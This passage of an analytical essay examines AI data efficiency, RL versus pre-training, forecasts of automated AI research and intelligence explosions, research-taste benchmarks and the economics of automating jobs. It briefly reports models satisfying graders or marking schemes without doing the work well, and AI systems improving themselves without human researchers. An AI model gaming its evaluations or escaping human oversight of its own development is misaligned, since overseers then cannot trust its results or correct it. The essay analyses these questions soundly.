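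Ord is more concerned about cost, because a developer pays for training once but for reasoning every time someone uses the model. He has also argued, based on charts that OpenAI published, that it takes 10,000 times more RL computation to match the benefit of 100 times more reasoning.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that the gains come largely with longer reasoning but expects the cost to fall quickly. One OpenAI model used 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and another used 5 million that December. The later model had a higher price per token, so the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold. Epoch roughly estimates that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold every year. It considers the 10,000-fold figure unreliable because Ord read it off a few points on charts with no numbers on one axis. Epoch also points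 out that RL lets models do some tasks that their predecessors couldn't do with any amount of reasoning.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes the separate objection that only a rise in a model's cost relative to a person's should count as inference scaling. A model uses more tokens on a day's work than on an hour's, but a person would also charge more for the longer task. The objection weakens Ord's economic conclusion but doesn't affect the percentages in the table, because both models answered the same questions.

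More recent models have also improved without longer reasoning. Even with reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 than GPT-5.6 Sol had two months earlier. The scores don't show which stage of training was responsible.

### Training on reasons

The choice of data in late-stage training may matter as much as the method. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic describe experiments on how older Claude models behave in ethical dilemmas. Training a model on examples close to the test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing their own dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test almost to zero, although it had not practised acting in such situations itself. Training on documents explaining how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about AI systems behaving well,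 also helped.

This is some of the best evidence that late training can carry over to unfamiliar situations, and it bears on Patel's question about why models are so hard to teach. A model trained on examples may learn only what they have in common on the surface, whereas reasons also cover cases that nobody has listed. However, the experiments tested conduct rather than skill. The models could probably already tell good conduct from bad, so the training may have made an existing ability more reliable. The problem is also not solved in general. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

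### Gains that depend on both early and late training

Mid-training and reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable at tasks it already solves some of the time. For its skills to extend to longer or less familiar problems, pre-training must first teach it the component skills well enough for it to succeed occasionally, and mid-training or reinforcement learning must then use problems near the limit of its ability.

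Shen, Li and colleagues measured this dependence in chess. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then on examples of reasoning about positions, and finally with RL on puzzles. The score after RL followed

score = f(L) + g × log₁₀(C/C₀)

where L is the pre-training loss, C is the computation spent on RL and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. A lower L meant a higher score for the same amount of RL. The slope g, the gain from each tenfold increase in RL, rose with the amount of pre-training data. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

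Because of this, cutting pre-training short to leave more of the budget for RL was a poor choice on small budgets. The best share for RL rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened good moves that the models already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. This helps explain why success within 16 attempts improved much less than success on the first attempt, and why extra pre-training often improved the 16-attempt success rate more than RL did.

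If a model lacks a basic skill, it probably has to be taught that skill early in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that adding missing retrieval and reasoning skills after pre-training fails unless the extra training lasts about as long as pre-training. It recommends mixing reasoning examples into the data from an early stage. Olmo 3's mathematics score did more than double after a short mid-training stage, but its base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, so mid-training could build on skills that were partly there.

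## What the bottleneck implies for automating AI research

Laboratories hope that AI systems will take over AI research and then find a way for models to learn from less data. The plan looks circular, because research involves problems with few examples, which is where current models are weakest. It could still succeed if models can learn to do research with current learning methods, using the huge amount of code, papers and experimental results that a laboratory can give them.

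### Opposite forecasts from the same gap

Byrnes expects human-level AI to need only "one consumer gaming GPU", even for training from scratch, once somebody finds a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He bases this mainly on his estimate of how much computation the brain does, and less on the data gap. If he is right, the date of human-level AI depends on when someone finds that algorithm, and there might be little warning because the discoverer wouldn't need a data centre.

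Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance of general AI before the end of 2032 below 0.1%. Bouchard argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data, that more computation can't make up for slow learning, and that nobody knows how to make AI learn faster. On this view AI can't automate research, because few jobs change as constantly as a researcher's. Part of the argument is now outdated, because Bouchard claimed in late 2025 that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field, and within a year models had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. A probability below 0.1% also implies that someone is very unlikely to find the missing method soon, which is hard to justify when nobody knows how difficult it is to find.

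Byrnes sees no contradiction between the two positions, since he and Bouchard both think current algorithms lack something fundamental. A missing idea could arrive next year or in fifty years, and we can't infer which from the size of the data gap.

In AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI systems overcome their own poor data efficiency on the way to superintelligence. They begin 2027 about as data-efficient as the models of 2025. Thousands of copies then do AI research, and by October the best system is only about 4,000 times less compute-efficient than the brain. By the end of the year, the best system needs less data than a person. The October figure measures compute because the scenario's writers had trouble defining data efficiency.

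A commenter on Knoche's essay expects an intermediate outcome, in which much larger versions of today's models would count as general AI but would learn deep skills too slowly to improve themselves quickly. A better method could still change this within a year of its invention. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems spread about that fast, becoming central to every frontier model during 2025.

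Much of the disagreement is about whether a system that learns slowly can design one that learns quickly. The slow learner only has to master one occupation, AI research, and a laboratory can afford to collect far more data for that occupation than for most others. Research on sample efficiency also gives quick feedback. Experiments like those of Mandal and colleagues end in a single measured loss, so reinforcement learning has a clear score to optimise. But there are only a few discoveries as important as the transformer to learn from, and the next one may not resemble them.

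### How the AI Futures model treats data

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a quantitative model, also from the AI Futures Project, that combines training computation and software efficiency into one quantity, effective compute. Software efficiency improves through research, which depends on labour, computation for experiments and "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In the model, AI automates coding first and research taste later, and then improves itself without human researchers.

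This model has no variable for sample efficiency. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, explains that the model implicitly assumes data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress. He guesses that modelling data separately would make the forecast a bit later, especially if synthetic data can't fully replace real data. In December 2025 he moved his own median for automated coding from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because of possible data bottlenecks and because the model might contain mistakes he didn't know about.

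His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo considers data efficiency and continual learning the most plausible limits on current methods. He wouldn't be surprised if progress so far had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level. But he doubts that either problem has to be solved before AI research can be automated. Larger models trained in far more varied environments might automate nearly all of it, and a company could make up for slow learning by pooling the experience of all its deployed agents.

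Their main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2030. In the April update, Kokotajlo (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his to mid-2030, because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. In August the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. These forecasts assume that nothing, such as government intervention, keeps development from going as fast as is technically feasible.

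Their forecasts put general ability only slightly later. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a copy of the August post, points out that Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was then less than 2.5 years away, which would be early 2029 at the latest.

The August update introduced a simpler method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading laboratories. The method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo takes the current uplift to be 2, the doubling time to be five months and the uplift at the Automated Coder milestone to be 20. The wait is then

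5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which gives spring 2028. The current uplift is uncertain. A study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks these figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to spring 2029, and starting from 4 would move it to autumn 2027.

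If a shortage of data has already limited how much AI helps programmers, the trend reflects that. But the forecast would be too early if the shortage gets worse as AI takes on harder coding work. An Automated Coder might also arrive when forecast but then take much longer to learn the rest of a researcher's job.

### Forethought's three kinds of shortage

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of data that a laboratory might lack before or during a software intelligence explosion. Such an explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems improve AI software without needing much more hardware.

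| Kind of shortage | What is missing | Before AI matches human researchers | During the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data of a kind the laboratory already has | Already reduces the gains from larger pre-training runs | Not significant |
| Quality | Better demonstrations of the same skills | Already reduces those gains too | Harder to improve above the level of top experts |
| Coverage | Any examples of a given skill | Laboratories may have to create data for many research tasks | New techniques have no human writing about them |

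Forethought thinks data could significantly delay the start of an intelligence explosion. There is plenty of data on coding but much less that shows good research taste. If reinforcement learning transfers poorly between tasks, labs may have to record researchers' screens or build a training environment for most parts of the job. This is a serious possibility, because the models in Xi and colleagues' experiments improved little outside the environment they trained in.

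Forethought dates the start of the explosion to when a company would make about as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. At that point, AI would be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than people, but probably still worse at learning from a few examples. People and AI together might then make ten times as much progress as people alone.

Forethought thinks the quantity of data matters little after that, because software progress means getting the same result with less computation and data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment.

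The shortage of training data about new techniques creates what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models can work with the transformer because they were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and codebases that use it in different ways. When AI systems invent something equally important, no such material will exist. They may then match people on today's techniques but fall behind them on the techniques that AI systems invent.

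An AI that discovers a technique could add a paper about it to the next model's training data. A few papers might be enough for a person, but a model that learns inefficiently would need a large and varied collection of text and code about the technique. Generating that collection takes computation, and models often learn less from synthetic data than from human data. A laboratory can generate the data anyway or avoid techniques that require it, and either choice slows progress. It can also reduce the amount of data needed by improving sample efficiency.

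Tests on Cangjie, Huawei's new programming language, suggest that models' disadvantage on unfamiliar material could be modest in some cases. Giving the models documentation and letting them run code removed about two-thirds of their errors. Cangjie resembles older languages, though, and a new theory of learning might be harder to learn from documentation.

The shortage of quality comes from a "human-quality ceiling", roughly the standard of the best data that a laboratory can easily get from human experts or from things those experts have built. Developers have so far improved data by moving towards this ceiling, first by filtering out bad web pages and more recently by paying experts for demonstrations. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. There is no data above the ceiling to collect, so AI systems have to make data better than any they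 have seen.

Forethought expects this to be harder but possible. A model can think about a problem for a long time and then train on the result, and checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Reinforcement learning already produces some data above the ceiling. Existing data in many areas is already close to the ceiling, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

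Forethought would be surprised if the tax and the ceiling together more than doubled the length of the explosion. This is a judgement, not the output of a model.

### Whether progress would still accelerate

Forethought's argument depends on the handicap slowing research by about the same factor at every stage. Suppose that without the handicap, each major improvement in AI would take two-thirds as long as the one before, so that three successive improvements take 12, 8 and 5.3 months. A constant handicap multiplies all three times by the same number, so each improvement still takes two-thirds as long as the last. If the handicap compounds, the times shrink more slowly and may not shrink at all.

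| Tax on each step | First step | Second | Third | Total if the pattern never stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8 | 5.3 | 3 years |
| 1.5-fold every time | 18 | 12 | 8 | 4.5 years |
| 2-fold every time | 24 | 16 | 10.7 | 6 years |
| Starts at 1.1-fold, grows 1.1-fold per step | 13.2 | 9.7 | 7.1 | 4.1 years |
| Starts at 1.5-fold, grows 1.5-fold per step | 18 | 18 | 18 | No limit |

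In this example, progress keeps accelerating as long as the tax grows by less than half at each step. Forethought's claim is therefore correct if the tax is constant or grows slowly.

The tax might grow because techniques build on each other. A model could understand the first new technique by comparing it with familiar ones, but the fifth might depend on four others that humans haven't written about either. This growth probably has a limit, because once none of the human material is relevant, it can't become any less relevant. The tax would shrink if each generation of models learned more efficiently. A large tax that keeps compounding therefore seems less likely than one that rises for a few steps and then levels off or falls.

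The handicap could also do more than slow each step down. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If hardware is fixed and research speeds up in proportion to software efficiency, the next doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one, but research runs twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2

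times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Treating each step in the example as one doubling, r is about 2.4.

Making all research 50% more expensive doesn't change r, but losing a source of progress can lower it. Forecasters estimate r from past progress, some of which came from better data that people had already created. If half the past doublings came from that source and AI can't replace it, r drops to 1.2, and each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. If two-thirds did, r drops to 0.8, and each doubling takes about 1.2 times as long as the last, so progress slows down. Two-thirds is about data's share in Patel's experiment when the separate gains are compared on a logarithmic scale.

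That is a pessimistic case, because AI can replace at least some of this data. But Forethought accepts similar reasoning about computation. It halves its estimate of r if algorithms would improve only half as fast without larger training runs, and says this could plausibly prevent an explosion. The human-quality ceiling could lower r in the same way if making new data remains much less productive than collecting human data was.

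Acceleration is not certain even without a data problem. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures model, improvements in research taste alone made each doubling of research speed quicker than the last in only 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before.

### How long the gap might take to close

If sample efficiency improves by a constant factor every year, the time to close the gap is

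years = log(gap) / log(yearly factor)

| Yearly improvement in sample efficiency | Thousandfold gap | Millionfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.11-fold | 65 years | 129 years |
| 3-fold | 6 years | 13 years |
| 10-fold | 3 years | 6 years |

The threefold and tenfold rates are assumptions. Some estimates of total software progress are about that high, but they measure savings in computation and include gains from better data. The 1.11-fold rate follows from Patel's recipe multiplier and is probably too low. Forethought finds it unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved.

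If AI's sample efficiency improves threefold a year from December 2026, a thousandfold gap between AI and people would close in early 2033. That is well after the latest published median forecasts for automated coding. If those forecasts are also right, AI will automate coding while still learning much less efficiently than people.

Automated research would then shorten the wait. Forethought suggests that people and AI together might make progress ten times faster at parity. With that speed-up, a thousandfold gap would take about 7.5 months to close at the threefold rate and 6.5 years at the 1.11-fold rate, so the underlying rate matters even if AI takes over the research. These figures are optimistic, since extra effort brings diminishing returns and experiments still need computation.

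### AI-led research so far

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

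These reports are evidence that models that learn slowly can do a growing share of AI research. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, observes that coding agents suddenly became useful in late 2025 without any progress he could see on continual learning. As far as he knows, more data, more computation and reinforcement learning were enough.

Wiblin doubts that coding skill will carry over to the rest of research, some of which is messy, has slow feedback and could lag behind coding by many years. If coding takes up 40% of a team's time and AI makes it 20 times faster, the team works only 1.6 times faster overall. Reliability is also a problem. METR's rule of thumb is that, among tasks a model completes half the time on average, it always succeeds at a third, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest, so retrying helps only with the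 tasks it sometimes completes.

### How well models choose experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures research taste separately from coding. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while the same second AI writes and runs the code every time. Each of the eight tasks is limited to 40 hours of computation on one graphics processor.

Some of the tasks resemble research on data efficiency. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the real tasks secret but give an example they didn't use. In it, the model has to choose 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, so that a small network trained on the selection predicts unseen text as well as possible.

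Twenty-four experts attempted the tasks, and the best human attempt at each one was the standard. A model's score is its compute multiplier relative to that attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

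This is strong evidence that a data-hungry model can be good at part of research. But the final results have improved more slowly. Performance, measured by the quality of the best solution within the 40 hours, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

The tasks also give unusually clear feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be confident about the drop. The experts had known the scoring method, so this comparison puts the model at a disadvantage. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The best experts began by measuring the random variation between runs and later ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

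Jaffe and Sherburn then put the three-month trend, converted to a rate per unit of general capability, into the AI Futures model with Kokotajlo's August settings. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The chance rose from 51% to 88% that better research taste alone would make each doubling of research speed take less time than the one before. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that untested skills, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve as quickly as the tested ones.

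They also put the trend into an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. If AI did all the research, progress sustained itself over most of the range Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the research budget still went to people, progress sustained itself at best in the upper half of that range. A data bottleneck that kept people necessary for even a few kinds of research could therefore matter a great deal.

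Other evidence on choosing experiments is weaker. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six frontier models propose and rank small experiments based on seven recent papers about language processing. A separate system attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI auditors judged the results. The auditors rated 194 as sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these as both non-obvious and beyond the original paper. The models' top-ranked experiments matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke could not show that they were better choices than the experiment each model listed first.

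Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality. Most tuned a known recipe or combined known components. A few changed a component, but none contained a component that was absent from the literature. A search through about 1,600 more experiments from the best runs found no such component either. The experts' submissions were no more original. Of these, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% changed one. Forty hours of computation may be too little for anyone to invent a new method.

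Researchers combined regularisation, averaging and distillation, which all existed already, into methods that need 5 to 17.5 times less text. AI systems can search for more combinations like these, and the savings might close a thousandfold gap without a new invention if enough of them multiply. If closing the gap instead requires the undiscovered algorithm that Byrnes expects, neither TasteVal nor the laboratories' figures show whether AI could find it.

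## What the bottleneck implies for automating other work

Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that poor sample efficiency may matter little for a task that millions of people need done. Someone who had to read every public code repository before she could program would never repay the cost of her education, but a developer can train a model on those repositories once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. Patel takes the laboratories' revenue as evidence that adding common tasks to the training distribution is very valuable, however inefficiently models learn them.

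### What a skill costs per use

Suppose a developer spends F dollars teaching a model a skill, customers use the skill n times, and running the model costs c dollars each time. Each use then costs

F/n + c

As a rough example, suppose 200 experts each spend 500 hours writing examples and marking schemes at $100 an hour, which comes to $10 million. Mechanize, a company that sells RL tasks, estimates in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that the computation for one task costs $480 per training run if a model makes 64 attempts and uses 500,000 tokens in each, at $15 per million tokens. Using the task in five runs costs $2,400. With 2,000 such tasks, computation adds $4.8 million, so F is $14.8 million. Suppose also that c is $1 and that a person would charge $30 for the same piece of work.

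| Number of uses | Cost per use now | Cost per use if teaching the skill took a thousandth of the data and computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $1.01 | $1.00 |
| 1 million | $15.80 | $1.01 |
| 10,000 | $1,481 | $2.48 |
| 100 | $148,001 | $149 |

The model becomes cheaper than the person after about 510,000 uses now, and would after about 510 if sample efficiency improved a thousandfold. That improvement would save about a cent per use on a task that people do a billion times, but it would turn automating a task they do ten thousand times from a losing investment into a good one.

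Anthropic's accounts give some support to the argument about common tasks, although they don't separate common tasks from rare ones. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly twice its spending on computing and infrastructure. It also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026), but computing can explain only a small part of that loss.

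### Why laboratories buy skills one at a time

Patel earlier treated the same kind of training as a bad sign. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes an industry that builds RL environments, which are practice settings with scored tasks. A model might learn to use a web browser in one and to build financial models in Excel in another. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments in a year.

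Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job, the money laboratories spend on building specific job skills into them is wasted, and if they won't, general AI is not close. People don't have to rehearse every program they might one day use. He also rejects the idea that the spending is a step towards automated AI research, since an automated researcher wouldn't need to make a consultant's slides. He thinks laboratories build in these skills because they expect models to keep generalising and learning poorly.

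Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that better data explains much of recent progress. Millidge thinks that covering all human skills by paying experts for examples would be extremely slow and expensive. A commenter on the essay replies that the spending is still profitable, and describes a company that finds a valuable skill its models lack, builds training data for it, includes the data in the next training run and then moves on to another skill. Such a company might automate most jobs within about a decade, even if its models never learned as efficiently as people. AI is also starting to do some of the work of building the data, which lowers the cost of each new skill.

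The cost formula supports this reply. If customers used the example skill 100,000 times a month, the developer would recover its $14.8 million in about five months, so a laboratory that expected models to learn on the job within two years would still make the investment. The spending therefore shows only that laboratories don't expect on-the-job learning within the payback period, a much weaker conclusion than Patel's.

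Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a different explanation in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with Patel. He says that RL environments are meant to produce generalisation, so developers don't need to cover every skill, just as they didn't need to show a model every possible sentence. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other text, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. He expects RL to follow the same path as its tasks become more varied. If he is right, each environment also makes other skills easier to add. The small models that Xi and colleagues trained improved little outside the environment they practised in, which is evidence against this view, but their training was far narrower than what Amodei has in mind.

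Patel's stronger argument is that people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company, though he accepts that it makes sense to build in common tools once. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. But they would have to train it for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then start again for her next small task. Most of those tasks belong in the bottom rows of the table.

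### Work that leaves no record

Both the cost formula and Patel's argument assume that a developer can get examples if it pays for them. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most work the useful examples don't exist. Many people have written about how to raise money for a company or negotiate with an armed group, but there are almost no step-by-step records of anyone doing either. He compares training on such writing to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Claude, for example, can write good advice about the card game *Dominion* but isn't great at playing it.

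Code is the main exception, because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself. Reed guesses that without the internet, people would have needed tens of billions of hours to create the data for AI coding. He thinks most other occupations are in that position now.

If Reed is right, better sample efficiency can't help until somebody collects data. Until then, only OOD generalisation helps.

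Reed doesn't think simulation can fill the gap, partly because AI systems in a data centre couldn't tell whether they were really improving. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Even in coding, he reports, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test based on real software projects. The problem would be worse for work the systems had never seen anyone do.

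Reed's more speculative reason, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that what customers want becomes known only when they choose between real products, so no simulator can contain that information in advance, however intelligent it is. He concludes that progress outside coding depends on putting AI to work throughout the economy and collecting the results. He expects this to be slow and expensive.

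The Hayekian argument is a better reason to doubt that AI could far surpass people than to doubt that it could match them, because a human marketing manager doesn't know how a new product will sell either. It is a good argument against the idea Reed mainly disputes, that automated AI research would quickly produce superintelligence in every field. It is much weaker against the automation of bookkeeping, where a competent person rarely has to discover what the market wants.

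### Whether a better learning algorithm would transfer

Forethought accepts that AI companies will initially lack data on most real-world work. It expects AI researchers to discover a highly sample-efficient learning algorithm during a software intelligence explosion, then apply it to other jobs. This requires an algorithm developed on digital tasks inside a data centre to be effective outside it.

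Forethought argues that learning algorithms transfer well to new domains, even though trained networks transfer poorly. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games when it trained on each. Engineers developed the transformer for language, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Forethought also cites the human brain, which evolved for hunting on the savanna but can learn string theory. AI companies would have an advantage over evolution because they could test for transfer deliberately. They might develop an algorithm on coding and mathematics, try it on accounting software, *World of Warcraft* and old government computer systems, and revise it until it worked on all of them.

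AlphaZero and the transformer show that an algorithm can work in a new field, but not that it will need little data there. AlphaZero needed millions of practice games, and transformers have needed very large datasets for images and robots as well as for text. AlphaZero's games also had exact rules and a definite winner, which most jobs lack.

Only the human example shows sample efficiency itself transferring. But people designed modern jobs around what other people can learn, so it isn't surprising that the human learning algorithm suits those jobs. An artificial algorithm could have different strengths, and some of those jobs could be much harder for it to learn.

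Reed anticipates Forethought's plan and doubts that researchers could choose between learning algorithms without realistic problems to test them on. Forethought replies that the range of digital tasks is already vast and that companies would have access to some real-world tasks too. These tasks seem enough to identify a much better algorithm for office work, most of which happens on a computer, but they may not be enough for work that depends on long relationships or physical skill.

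### A thousand people for four months

Even an efficient learner needs some data on each job. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each occupation could record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras for four months. Together they would produce

1,000 × 4/12 ≈ 333 years

of experience. For skills specific to one role, an AI would have to follow the person who does the job, as an apprentice does, and this would take longer.

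At 160 working hours a month, the recordings would total 640,000 hours. That is only about 1.4 times the driving data in the Waymo study by Baniodeh and colleagues, and less than a fifteen-thousandth of the labour that Reed thinks coding would have needed without the internet. It would be far too little data for today's methods. Forethought accounts for this by applying its estimate only after sample efficiency has reached roughly the human level.

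The estimate also treats 1,000 people working for four months as equivalent to one person working for three centuries. This is about right for rare events that happen independently. An event that a worker meets once in a 40-year career would appear about eight times in the recordings. An event that happens once in 1,000 working years would have only a 28% chance of appearing, though most human workers have never seen it either and rely on training or colleagues.

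The calculation fails for events that affect everyone at once. If there is no recession during the four months, none of the 1,000 people will record one. Accountants who start recording in June will miss the spring tax season. Hiring more people to record doesn't help, because they would all cover the same four months.

Slow feedback causes a similar problem. A bank's loan officers may approve thousands of loans in four months, but the recordings will end before most of the bad ones default, so the learner could copy the officers' decisions without finding out which were mistakes. It would help a lot if banks supplied old loan files with known outcomes. But many employers keep no such records for other kinds of work, such as how a manager handled a quarrel between two employees and whether that worked.

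Forethought worries most about whether organisations will share their data at all. A company's private data may be its main advantage over competitors, and AI firms now win business customers by promising never to train on those customers' data. Forethought expects two ways around this. An AI company could pay more than the data is worth to its owner, perhaps in shares, or it could train a separate model on one customer's data and let only that customer use it.

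The second arrangement gives up much of the benefit of pooling. If a firm has 20 people in a role, four months of recording gives fewer than seven years of experience, and the firm would have to record for almost 17 years to match the pooled total. Seven years is probably plenty for a learner as efficient as a person, but if the learner needs a hundred times as much data, the firm can't train it alone. Sample efficiency therefore also affects the bargaining power of companies that hold data AI developers want. Reed thinks these companies have far more power than they realise, and that AI laboratories may take over whole lines of business to get the data themselves.

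Deals could also fail because employees resist training their replacements, the law protects customers' data, or managers don't trust the AI company. Forethought still guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion, since firms that refused would fall behind. A year is plausible for office work that produces results within days or weeks, but looks too short for work that takes years to succeed or fail, unless good historical records exist.

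AI systems collect data as they work, and developers can combine what all the copies learn. Patel thinks this could become the main source of improvement, but with diminishing returns. The first thousand consulting agents would each learn a great deal, and the next thousand would each learn less.

### Three kinds of work

The forecasts are easier to compare if we sort work by how often the same task comes up and how easily someone can check the result.

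| Work | Example | What mainly sets the pace | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and checkable | Filing a small firm's taxes | Data coverage | Even odds by 2028 (Patel); end-to-end coding by early 2028 (Amodei) |
| Common but hard to check | Writing an article worth publishing | OOD generalisation | Very likely by 2035, with more doubt than for checkable work (Amodei) |
| Rare or changing | Classifying cells on one laboratory's slides | Sample efficiency | Even odds by 2032 (Patel) or by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) |

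**Common and checkable work.** Developers can buy or build the missing examples and recover the cost, so the pace of automation depends mostly on how quickly they cover each task. In June 2025, Patel forecast when AI would be able to do taxes, and Mowshowitz discusses the forecast in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Patel thought progress might be slow because a model could work for two hours before anyone could score the result, and because there was little recorded data on using a computer. Mowshowitz expects AI to do taxes sooner than Patel does, because a tax return breaks down into small steps, nearly all of them familiar and easy to check.

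The model doesn't need good out-of-distribution generalisation for the remaining steps if it can recognise an unfamiliar case and pass it to a person, as human employees routinely do. Mowshowitz also notes that training people is expensive, since a new employee may not be profitable for years.

**Common work that is hard to check** has plenty of examples but no reliable score. Developers can hire experts to write marking schemes, but a model can learn to satisfy the scheme without doing the job well. It would be easier if skills that a model learned on checkable tasks carried over. Amodei says that Anthropic already sees substantial transfer of this kind, but his remaining doubt about the next ten years is mostly about work that nobody can verify quickly, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

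Outside evidence suggests that the transfer is incomplete. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from the organisation's work. None of them, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's capability index, met its standard for an employee. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, an Epoch researcher had earlier forecast when AI could do parts of his job. He gave it a 10% chance of rebuilding the interactive web page of a complex economic model to his satisfaction by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027. Claude Code had produced a page that worked but was full of factual errors.

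The forecasts differ most on **rare or changing work**. Training a model for each task would be too expensive, so a model has to learn from a few examples or corrections on the job. Patel compares current methods to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. Mowshowitz answers that the notes can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and come with examples and purpose-built tools. Amodei thinks that a model with a million tokens of context can do the equivalent of days of human learning, and that longer contexts are an engineering problem. If they are right, the biologist might only need to put some labelled slides in the prompt.

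Patel asked Amodei when he would be as happy with an AI that had worked with him for six months as with a human video editor who had done the same. Amodei's hunch was one to three years, or early 2029 at the latest. Patel expects partial progress on learning from experience soon, but thinks human-level learning may take another five to ten years.

In 2025, Kokotajlo said his date was about four years earlier than Patel's because he expected automated coding to speed up AI research so much that an advance which seemed likely in 2032 would arrive in 2028. His forecast for rare work therefore depends on automated AI research, whereas forecasts for common work mostly don't. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks RL could eventually resemble how people learn at work, by noticing what went well and adjusting. Current models are worse than people at judging their own results and learn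 less from each one, but he regards both as differences of degree.

Most jobs mix these kinds of work, so AI can do most of the tasks in a job long before it can do the whole job. Suppose AI takes over the 90% of an accountant's hours that go to common tasks. She can then serve up to ten times as many clients, but each still needs her for the unusual cases. Whether firms employ fewer accountants depends on how much more accounting people want when it becomes cheaper. Patel would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in mid-2026, largely because AI makes their work more valuable.

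## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

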